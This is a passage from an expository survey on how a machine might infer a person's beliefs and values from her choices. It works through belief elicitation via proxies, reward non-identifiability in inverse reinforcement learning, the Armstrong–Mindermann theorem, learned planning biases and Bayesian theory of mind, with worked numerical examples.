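Tsakas gives a more extreme case. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and his wife privately puts the chance of his recovery at 10 per cent. Money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered and they could enjoy it together. Her best report under the quadratic rule is then 90 per cent. An economist who knew that the medical evidence supported 10 per cent would probably attribute her report to wishful thinking, even though her belief matches the evidence.

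No change to the payment formula can fix this, because every such scheme amounts to a menu of bets, one for each possible report. Two people who rank all bets the same way will choose the same bet, and so give the same report, even if their beliefs differ, so at least one of them must be misreporting. Karni (1999) proposed a scheme in which reports approach the true belief as the payments grow without limit, which makes it impractical on a limited budget.

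### Asking about something she has no stake in

Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy, a second event that is related to the event of interest but doesn't matter to the person once she knows how that event turned out. In the wife's case, the proxy is a clinical trial of a promising drug.

1. The wife learns that her husband has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Nobody tells her which he received.
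2. She gives two probabilities. If he recovers, she puts the chance that he had the placebo at 0.125. If he stays paralysed, she puts it at 0.75. A scoring rule pays for each answer, but only if the condition attached to that answer comes true.
3. The observer finds the probability of recovery, x, that fits these answers with the even chance she was told about. Solving 0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5 gives x = 0.4.
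4. Recovery on the placebo therefore has a probability of 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.1. Since a placebo does nothing for him, this is her belief about his recovery without any trial.

She has no reason to distort her answers in the second step. She is paid for her first answer only if he recovers, so every dollar at stake has the same value to her and the factor of 81 cancels. The same is true of her second answer, for which she is paid only if he is paralysed.

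The method assumes that, given her husband's health, she doesn't care whether he took the drug. This would be false if the drug had lasting side effects. The observer can't use her choices to test this assumption or Savage's, but can first consider what she cares about and then choose a suitable proxy. When no trial is available, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is a 50 per cent chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are noise.

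The January forecast would work for the householder. Suppose she knows from published records that it comes in 26 per cent of years. Bets on the forecast settled only in flood years, or only in dry ones, would reveal that she gives it a probability of 80 per cent in flood years and 20 per cent in dry ones. If x is her probability of a flood, the observer solves 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.26 and finds x = 0.1, which is reading A. If the records said 32 per cent, the answer would be 0.2, which is reading B. A flood siren would be a poor choice because she would care whether it sounded, since a warning would give her time to carry her furniture upstairs.

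Weak proxies magnify small errors. If the drug barely worked, the wife's two answers might be 48 and 51 per cent, implying a 32 per cent chance of recovery. If she had said 50 instead of 51, the implied chance would be zero. The proxy also needs at least as many possible values as there are states to ask about. Two answers are enough for one illness, but a world with thirty yes-or-no features has a billion outcomes, so the observer would need a proxy with a billion values.

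Even if we knew the householder's prior exactly, we could infer from her choices only how much more a dollar is worth to her in one state than in another, not how bad a flood is in itself. Subtracting 100 from her utility in a flood, whichever option she chooses, changes none of her insurance decisions. A machine advising her on a flood wall would need that number, because a wall changes the chance of a flood rather than what she is paid after one. Tsakas suggests saying that a person prefers whichever state makes an extra dollar worth more to her. This fits the example of the wife, but someone who would need money for nursing care if she fell ill could value a dollar more in sickness without wanting to be sick.

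The economist Jacques Drèze began another line of work in 1961, using cases where people can influence the event. If the householder turns down a cheap wall that would halve the risk, her refusal reveals something about how she feels about floods that no choice of insurance contract would. But the machine has to find such a case, and it also needs her estimate of how effective the wall would be.

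### Sequences of choices

One might hope that a long record of choices, each with consequences for the next, would succeed where one-off purchases fail. The arithmetic is discouraging. Take a person who moves among three states and has two actions in each. Her policy consists of three numbers, the probability that she takes the first action in each state. (An observer sees probabilities because of the passing tastes in the economists' model. Without such tastes, a perfect reasoner would reveal only which action she favours in each state.)

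The explanation of that policy has far more parts:

- One discount factor, β, for how much a reward counts if it comes a step later.
- Six rewards, one for each action in each state.
- Twelve beliefs about what happens next. For each of the six combinations of state and action, she has a probability for each of the three next states, and two of these determine the third.

That makes nineteen unknowns to explain three numbers. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22 because it counts all eighteen transition probabilities but only three rewards. On either count, the number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions, the policy consists of 100 numbers, and explaining it involves 20,001 unknowns, of which 19,800 are beliefs.

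Rawat and Rust show that a person's observed behaviour can always be explained exactly by assuming that her reward for each action, in each state, equals the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. With these rewards, all states would be worth the same to her, so she would have no reason to look ahead, and her behaviour would be compatible with any beliefs about the future. This explanation is useless as an account of what she wants, but further observation of her in the same surroundings cannot refute it.

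Even if the machine knows her beliefs and her discount factor, many reward functions fit. Let h be any function that gives a number to each state. Then the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s), with the sum taken over next states s′,

produces the same policy as the original reward r. Here s is the present state, a the action, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability she gives to s′ coming next. Researchers call this change reward shaping. It pays her a bonus for heading towards a state and takes the bonus back when she arrives. Over a whole sequence, the extra terms cancel except for −h at the starting state, which none of her actions can affect.

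Suppose a walker always takes the valley path, which leads to a tea room, instead of the hill path, which is worth 5 to her. Her discount factor is 0.9. One explanation is that she gets no reward from the valley itself and 10 from the tea room, which is worth 9 when she is a step away. Now let h be 10 at the tea room and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward makes the valley path worth 9 and the tea room worth nothing. Her walks are the same under both rewards, so we can't tell from them whether she values the tea room or the valley.

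If the tea room moves to the hill path, the two explanations predict different choices. A tea lover would now value the hill path at 5 + 9 = 14 and switch to it. A valley lover would keep to the valley, which is still worth 9 to her, against 5 for the hill path. A machine planning her next outing has to distinguish the two cases, but it cannot do so from her past walks. Her beliefs make her values even harder to infer. If she thought there was only an even chance of finding the tea room open, the same walks would fit a tea room worth 20 to her.

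### Assumptions that would settle it

The most common way to narrow down the possible combinations of beliefs and values is to assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which economists call rational expectations. An observer can then estimate the transition probabilities from what happens and assume the person believes them. In the small example, this removes twelve unknowns, and observers often treat the discount factor as known too. That still leaves six rewards to infer from three numbers, so the observer must also fix the reward for one action in each state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust call that step "far from innocuous", because a model that fixes those rewards at the wrong values can fit behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict what people will do after a change.

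A machine meant to improve on people's decisions can repeat their mistakes if it assumes that their beliefs are accurate. Suppose the machine has the correct flood risk, 8 per cent, and assumes that the householder believes the same figure. To explain her purchase, it must set her utility for an uninsured flood at −25, since 0.08 × −25 = −2. It will then advise her to insure whether she dislikes floods that much or overestimated the risk, because it has treated any error in her forecast as part of her values.

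The opposite assumption is that the observer already knows the rewards and needs to infer only beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). The study assumes a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and uses where players aim their serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. Knowing the rewards is not enough to identify beliefs, as the twelve unknown beliefs in the small example show, so the study also restricts the form a player's beliefs can take.

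This method suits tennis because the rules define winning and professionals presumably want to win. No rules define what the householder wants from her finances, so the method can assume a known goal mainly in cases where we already know what the person wants. It could still help in part if a person plays a game with an agreed aim. A machine may then learn how she forecasts that game, though it would have to guess whether she forecasts rivers in the same way.

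A more promising approach is to watch the same person in different surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent stay or swap within each pair. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. This is the standard gamble, except that the agent makes the choice instead of answering a question about it, and the experimenter can adjust the odds for all the states at once. For 100 states, roughly twenty experiments would determine every reward to within a hundredth of the difference between the worst and best rewards. The experiments leave open only the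 arbitrary unit and zero point, and the possibility that the agent doesn't care about anything and happened to act this way.

Real experimenters have less power. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was typically wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing each new maze to eliminate as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the true one. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them.

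These results depend on knowing what the agent expects in each environment. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every maze, which requires it to know where the walls are, but a mouse dropped into a new maze does not know this. If the experimenter also has to infer the agent's beliefs, each new environment adds more unknowns than data. For three states and two actions, adding a second environment increases the data from three numbers describing the agent's policy to six, but increases the unknowns from 19 to 31 because there are twelve more beliefs to infer.

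A change of surroundings does help if the machine can be sure what the person believes afterwards. Suppose the council builds a barrier, publishes a new flood risk of 7 per cent, and the householder accepts the figure. If reading A is right, she should still insure, since insuring is worth −1 and not insuring −1.4. If reading B is right, she should stop, since insuring is worth about −1.08 and not insuring −0.7. The machine could infer from her decision which of the two utility functions she has, and so what she believed before the barrier went up. This assumes that she believes the council and that the barrier changes nothing else she cares about. That is a much weaker assumption than that all her beliefs are accurate, and a machine could look for moments in a person's life when it is likely to hold.

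### What the machine can still predict

Some predictions do not depend on how the machine divides behaviour into beliefs and values. Suppose the walker's beliefs about the paths stay the same and the council charges a toll on the valley path. If the toll lowers her utility by 3, both the tea lover and the valley lover value that path at 6 and still take it. If it lowers her utility by 5, both value the path at 4 and switch to the hill. Reward shaping never affects these predictions, because subtracting the same known toll from both reward functions leaves them equivalent. Rawat and Rust point to work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) that identifies classes of such robust predictions. Predictions about what the walker would do if the tea room moved are not among them, because the move would change where the paths lead.

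The machine can also work with a range for the householder's estimate of the risk. She chose to insure at her own estimate, so the machine can safely insure her if it knows only that its estimate is at least as high as hers. Suppose it knows that she puts the risk between 5 and 20 per cent. Rescaling her utilities for each belief in that range shows that the machine should always insure her if the true risk is above 10.6 per cent and never if it is below 2.4 per cent. If the risk is between those figures, the machine has to find out more about her or leave the decision to her.

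In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out limits of this kind on predicting what an AI system will do in a new environment. They assume that the system chooses what it expects to work best and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people observed it. Their results apply to any system whose decisions can be represented by a causal model, however it works inside.

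In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers have data on recovery and blood pressure. The system will now advise patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the earlier data. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of these patients and the second in 80 per cent, while in the other the rates are 80 and 40 per cent. No record of the system's past decisions can show which set it believes, so observers cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

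They can still bound its preference. The smallest advantage that the system could see in treatment d over treatment e is

P(recovery and that blood pressure, given d) − P(recovery and that blood pressure, given e) − P(any other blood pressure, given e).

The last term comes from assuming the worst case, in which d would have failed and e would have worked for every patient whose blood pressure was different. In the example, 40 per cent of patients already had the relevant blood pressure. Half of those recovered on the first treatment and all of them on the second. The smallest possible advantage of the second treatment is therefore 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and that of the first is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. Observers could rule a treatment out only if the other's figure were above zero, so here they can rule out neither. Prediction is easier when the new situation resembles common cases in the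 old one. If 90 per cent of patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, and the recovery terms were 0.7 and 0.3, the smallest possible advantage would be 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, and observers could be sure that the system would not choose the inferior treatment.

Data from several environments tighten the bounds, and looser assumptions about the system widen them. If its beliefs may differ from the observed frequencies by up to 0.1, the figure for the first treatment falls from −0.8 to −0.88 and the figure for the second from −0.4 to −0.55. If observers know that something in the environment has changed but not how, they can rule out nothing. Behaviour reveals almost nothing about some beliefs, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can never establish whether the system thinks a decision would have turned out equally well for the same person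 in a different social group.

All these calculations assume that the system's values are known, because observers measure the outcome it is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own notion of health, which observers cannot see. If at least 90 per cent of patients who are healthy by the measurements are also healthy by the system's notion, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing is known about how that notion relates to the measurements, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and observers cannot rule out either treatment from past behaviour.

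## When people reason imperfectly or are still learning

The householder and the walker in the earlier examples always chose the option with the highest expected utility. Real people misjudge odds, plan badly and give in to temptation. A machine that watches them must therefore infer how they turn their values into behaviour, as well as what they believe and what they want. Researchers call this process, whether sound or faulty, the planner.

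### One habit, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a planner p as a function that maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her beliefs about the world. Finding her prior would mean dividing the planner further.

In the easiest version of the problem, the observer understands the environment perfectly and already knows what the person would do in every situation. It only has to split the person's policy π into a planner p, which describes how they choose actions, and a reward function R, which describes what they want. But if a man always takes the stairs when he could take the lift, at least three different pairs of p and R fit his behaviour.

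| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for what he does, 0 for anything else |
| Does whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what he does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

In the first row he likes the stairs, in the second he dislikes them and reliably does what is worst for him, and in the third he doesn't care. Pairs of these three kinds can explain any behaviour. The habit in the third row ignores rewards, so it would fit any other reward function too. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which says that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

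New environments helped Amin and Singh's experimenter only because the experimenter could assume that the agent chose well. Without that assumption, the experimenter could not distinguish a perfect maximiser of R from a perfect minimiser of −R, because the two behave identically in every possible maze.

Hardly anyone would take the second and third explanations seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann don't either, but they argue that our reasons for rejecting them can't come from observing the man. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption.

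A machine that has to act for the man can't fully hedge against not knowing his reward function. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, that whatever the machine does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the machine must choose between the stairs and the lift for the man, and each is worth something between −1 and 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, and committing to either option could produce it. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no rule guarantees less.

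This result is about the worst case. A machine that assigned some reward functions far higher probabilities than others could do well on average, but those probabilities would have to come from something other than the man's behaviour.

### Why simpler explanations are not safer

An obvious suggestion is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit their data. A man who always acts against his own interests sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Their argument has four steps:

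1. Any pair that explains the man's policy also generates it, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer who has the policy can write each of the three contrived pairs with a few more lines of code. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more symbols. Whatever the true explanation is, its exact opposite is about as simple.
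4. The true explanation is more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify where the man goes wrong and by how much.

The first three steps depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing it, have short programs. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stood for the true explanation and every other explanation was very long. A preference for simplicity would then select the true explanation. They regard such a language as unreasonable but acknowledge that deciding what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

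The fourth step is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's reasoning would have to quantify every such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people differed over which choices between certain gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

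If the conjecture is true, preferring simpler explanations does harm. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program. An explanation that needed 100 more bits than a contrived one would start with less than 10⁻³⁰ times the contrived one's probability. No observation could correct this, because both predict the same behaviour. If the conjecture is false, the third step still holds, and we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

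Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones makes no real difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three contrived pairs but still allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a man follows a fixed habit on weekdays and maximises a contrived reward at weekends.

### False beliefs and faulty planning

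The planner matters for learning priors because a false belief and a planning error can lead to the same act. Suppose a walker reaches a bakery, where stopping is worth 4 to her. A tea room two hours further on is worth 10. On reflection, she would discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per hour, so the tea room is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now. The sky will stay clear all day, so she should walk on, but she stops at the bakery.

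She may have a false belief. If she thinks there is an even chance each hour of a storm that would end her outing, the tea room is worth only (0.9 × 0.5)² × 10, or about 2. Or she may expect clear skies but plan badly, applying a factor of 0.45 in the moment instead of 0.9. The tea room is then worth 0.45² × 10, which is the same number. Because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the two explanations also give the same values for paths of any other length.

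If the machine is wrong about her planning, it will be wrong about her beliefs or her values. If it assumes she discounts by 0.9, it will infer that the short-sighted walker fears storms and show her a forecast she already believes. If it assumes her beliefs are accurate, it will mistake the misinformed walker for an impatient one and may not show her the forecast that would change her mind. If it assumes both her beliefs and her planning are sound, it will infer that the tea room is worth at most 4.94 to her.

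*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say he underestimated the work. A machine that treats all mistakes as random noise has no reason to favour that explanation over the opposite one, that he overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A machine that attributes his behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, but the paper notes that he would not want it to delete his draft so that he could repeat them.

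Looking inside the person's head might settle some of these cases. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even watching her in other games, which would satisfy most people, relies on the many assumptions we already make about how people reason when we interpret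 one another's behaviour.

### Testing the modest assumptions

The main reply to the theorems is that modest assumptions about human reasoning are enough to infer what people want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. They hope that, given a small set of these assumptions, everything else could be inferred from data. The dispute is therefore about how much a machine has to assume and how accurate its assumptions have to be.

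Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly. The other five had systematic faults: two gave too much weight to the near future, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate the planner, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

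| What the method assumed | Share of available reward, averaged over all 12 |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, true rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 grids | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with no starting point | 2.6% |

All three learned versions assumed that a person plans in the same way in every grid. That assumption alone is not enough to identify the reward, because someone who minimises −R behaves the same as someone who maximises R in every grid. Once the researchers added either some known rewards or a near-perfect planner as a starting point, learning the person's planning faults worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones.

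The version with no starting point got almost nothing, but it predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. A machine can therefore predict people's behaviour more accurately while learning less about what they want.

Shah and colleagues still considered their results mixed, because the neural network was a poor substitute for an exact calculation. For all six noise-free people, an exact method that assumed nearly perfect planning beat the version with known rewards, usually scoring 96 per cent or more. However, it scored only 8.7 per cent for the noisy version of the perfect planner, where the learned planner scored 91.4. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the loss of accuracy from using one may be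 smaller now. Because of the theorem, even better networks would still need a starting assumption.

A machine's assumptions may not have to be exact. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represented faults in reasoning as changes to the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of being in a state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)), where the sum is over next states s′.

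Here P gives the probability of each next state, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Replacing the maximum with a softer choice produces noise, lowering γ produces short-sightedness, and changing P produces false beliefs. For example, people who overestimate their control over events treat likely outcomes as nearly certain. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one has this effect. With two possible outcomes, it raises a belief of 80 per cent to 94 per cent.

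In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating systematic faults as noise could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. But when the machine was given the right kind of fault but the wrong strength, it often did much better than if it had assumed noise. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed limit on how far ahead the person looks. This supports the modest-assumptions reply, but the machine must still include roughly the right kind of fault among those it considers. Each simulated person also had only one fault, whereas the student with the late paper may have been both overoptimistic and impatient.

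Faults in reasoning can even be useful to an observer who models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her gave the observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four possibilities. But to benefit, the observer needs a precise model of the fault, which requires much more than knowing its general kind.

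### Imperfect demonstrators and limited foresight

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that people plan well. Its method needs only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, and does not model their mistakes. It keeps every reward function under which all of the people stay within their limits.

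Suppose a machine is learning how much a café's owner values serving tea and coffee, and the two values add up to 1. One waiter serves tea 60 per cent of the time, and the machine knows that he falls at most 0.1 short of the best policy. If coffee were worth much more than tea, he would fall further short, so tea must be worth at least 0.417. Similar reasoning shows that it is worth at most 0.625. A second waiter, who serves tea 90 per cent of the time and falls at most 0.05 short, raises the lower limit to 0.472, so the range can shrink without either waiter being perfect. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the demonstrators and tight enough limits on how far they fall short, this method can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody comes close to the best behaviour. They also construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on noisy choice and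 the other on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error that their method avoids.

The limits are hard to set, because to know that a waiter falls at most 0.1 short, someone must already have a good idea of how well he does by the owner's true values. If the limit is too strict, it may exclude the true reward function, and no later evidence can bring it back, because adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. The method replaces a detailed theory of human error with one number for each person, but that number is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Some ambiguity also remains however many people the machine observes, because a reward function that values everything equally makes all behaviour equally good and so satisfies every limit.

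*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for people looking ahead by different amounts in different situations, whereas standard methods assume that they take the whole future into account. It trains several policies on a single reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later. A separate part of the model learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation, since someone may look further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic. In the study, 52 participants guided a simulated pedestrian across a road, and 47 drove a simulated car along a highway. For the driving task, the policies' horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

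On episodes it had not seen, the model correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9 per cent for the standard method. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent. Its measures of foresight also correlated with participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement, which suggests that they reflect something real about the people. But Shah and colleagues' grids show why better predictions don't prove that a model has found the right values. In this case, the inferred reward function was consistent with the standard method's, and the gain came mainly from a better account of how people plan.

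### People who are still learning

All of these methods assume that the way a person chooses doesn't change while the machine observes them. But someone new to a streaming service may not yet know which films she likes, so her early choices partly reflect beliefs she will soon give up. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much she enjoys them. What the observer can find out depends on how she learns.

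Their first kind of learner has vanishing average regret. After T choices, her total regret compared with always choosing the best option is at most f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks towards zero. She may make many mistakes, but they become a negligible share of her choices. An observer can find her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 covers the first guess, made before she has chosen anything, and after that the observer repeats her mistakes one step late. If her choices also affect which situation she faces next, the extra regret is at most 1 for each possible situation.

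The observer cannot find out how much she values the other options. Suppose she has four genres to choose from and watches a thriller every time. She may enjoy all four equally, at 0.25 each, or thrillers may be worth 1 to her and the rest nothing. She has no regret in either case. The two values for thrillers differ by 0.75, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.375 in one of the two cases, however long the observer watches her. This would matter if thrillers disappeared from the service, since the observer would not know what to recommend instead.

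The second kind of learner ends up Boltzmann-rational. Her estimates of the rewards become accurate, but she still chooses worse options some of the time, and how often she chooses each one shows how much she values it. If p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a, there are n options, and the rewards add up to a known total σ, the observer can estimate

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options) + σ/n.

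Here β measures how reliably she picks the better options. Suppose that β is 1, σ is 0, and she chooses thrillers 50 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 20 per cent. The estimates are about 0.48 for thrillers, −0.04 for comedies and −0.44 for documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that once she has tried every option, the average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. Their guarantee is weaker if she rarely picks one of the options, because the observer has little evidence about it.

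The estimates depend on the known total σ, a normalisation. In a single repeated choice, it only fixes the zero point, which is arbitrary. When choices lead to other choices, the observer recovers the long-run value of each action in each state, and needs a separate known total for every state. The observer can never infer those totals from her behaviour, and changing them produces the same ambiguity as reward shaping.

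The results for the two kinds of learner are as follows, both for single repeated choices and for sequences.

| What the observer tries to learn | Vanishing average regret | Converging to Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Her best option | proved possible | conjectured |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational person with her values would choose | proved impossible | conjectured |
| The value of every option | proved impossible | proved possible, given the normalisation |

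For a single repeated choice, the proof that an observer can recover a learner's values also helps the observer find her best option. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 0.02 worse than the one that is best. Finding the best option is still a conjecture because the conjectured result is stronger. The total error would grow only with the square root of the number of choices and would not depend on how rarely she picks her least favourite option.

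Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann-rationality is a poor model of human limitations, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly how much she values everything. Neither result lets the observer work out what she believed at the start. Both rely on her beliefs becoming accurate, or at least accurate enough for her to choose well, so that her early mistakes matter less over time. That is reasonable for films, which she may choose hundreds of times. But when someone buys one house by a river, or decides once whether to have an operation, the observer has no later choices of the same kind to learn from.

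## Methods that infer beliefs and values together

Many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour, but a machine doesn't have to treat them all as equally likely. If it starts with a probability for each combination, it can use what a person does to raise some of these probabilities and lower others. The results depend partly on where it started, as the proofs of non-identifiability imply they must. Most methods of this kind share a basic algorithm:

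1. List the combinations of goal and belief that the person might have, and give each one a starting probability.
2. For each combination, calculate how likely she would be to choose each available action.
3. When she acts, multiply the probability of each combination by the probability it gave to that action, and rescale the results to add up to one.
4. Within each combination, update her beliefs to allow for anything she has just seen. Then return to the second step for her next action.

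If g is her goal, b₀ her initial belief, and a₁ to a_T her actions, the result is

P(g, b₀ | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × P(a₁ | b₀, g) × … × P(a_T | b_{T−1}, g).

P(g) and P(b₀) are the machine's probabilities about her. Her own prior is part of b₀, so the machine needs a prior over the priors she might have.

### Two cafés

A woman walks past café A and has lunch at café B. The machine's data show that A was open, but not which café she prefers or whether she believed A was open. It starts by assigning a probability of 25 per cent to each of the four combinations of preference and belief, and assumes people take their best option 90 per cent of the time.

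| She prefers | She believes A is | Starting probability | Chance that she walks on to B | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| A | closed | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| B | open | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| B | closed | 25% | 90% | 32% |

The chance that she prefers A is now 36 per cent. A machine that assumed she knew A was open would estimate it at 10 per cent.

The machine has to keep the whole table, because the separate totals for preference and belief don't show how the two are connected. The totals give a 36 per cent chance that she prefers A and a 64 per cent chance that she thought A was closed. But the chance that she prefers A should fall to 10 per cent if she says she knew A was open, and rise to 50 per cent if she says she thought it was closed.

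Watching her take the same walk again would hardly help. The chance that she prefers A would be 34 per cent after two walks and would settle at 33 per cent after many more, because three of the combinations predict the walk equally well.

Suppose instead that she later sees that A is open and goes in. Whatever she believed before, she would now go in 90 per cent of the time if she prefers A and 10 per cent of the time if she prefers B. The chance that she prefers A rises from 36 to 83 per cent. The chance that she thought A was closed on the first day also rises, from 64 to 83 per cent, because that would explain why someone who prefers A walked past it. If she had seen that A was open and walked past again, the chance that she prefers A would have fallen to 6 per cent.

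A change in what someone knows can therefore let the machine separate her beliefs from her values, provided that her values stay the same and the machine can detect what she has learned. The council's flood barrier made this possible in the householder's case. If the woman prefers B and only wanted a change on the second day, the machine will probably infer a preference she doesn't have and a mistake she didn't make.

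### Using what a person could see

Cognitive scientists developed this approach to explain how people reason about each other's beliefs and desires, an ability they call theory of mind. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models this ability as joint inference about a person's beliefs and desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models observers who also infer what the person has seen.

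An observer who knows what the woman sees along the way can separate her beliefs from her values within a single walk. Suppose she walks towards café A, reaches a corner from which she can see its door, and turns back to café B. She probably wanted to eat at A and found it closed, since someone who preferred B would have had little reason to go as far as the corner. The observer must know where the door comes into view to draw this conclusion.

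The approach also assumes that a person updates her beliefs from what she perceives and already knows, then pursues her desires as efficiently as she can, as *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* explains. The paper says this model succeeds at least in constrained environments where few beliefs and desires are possible. It also argues that observers narrow down the possibilities using what they know about the particular person, which the basic model leaves out. In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues cite evidence that adults infer beliefs and desires together from someone's path, and study how this ability develops.

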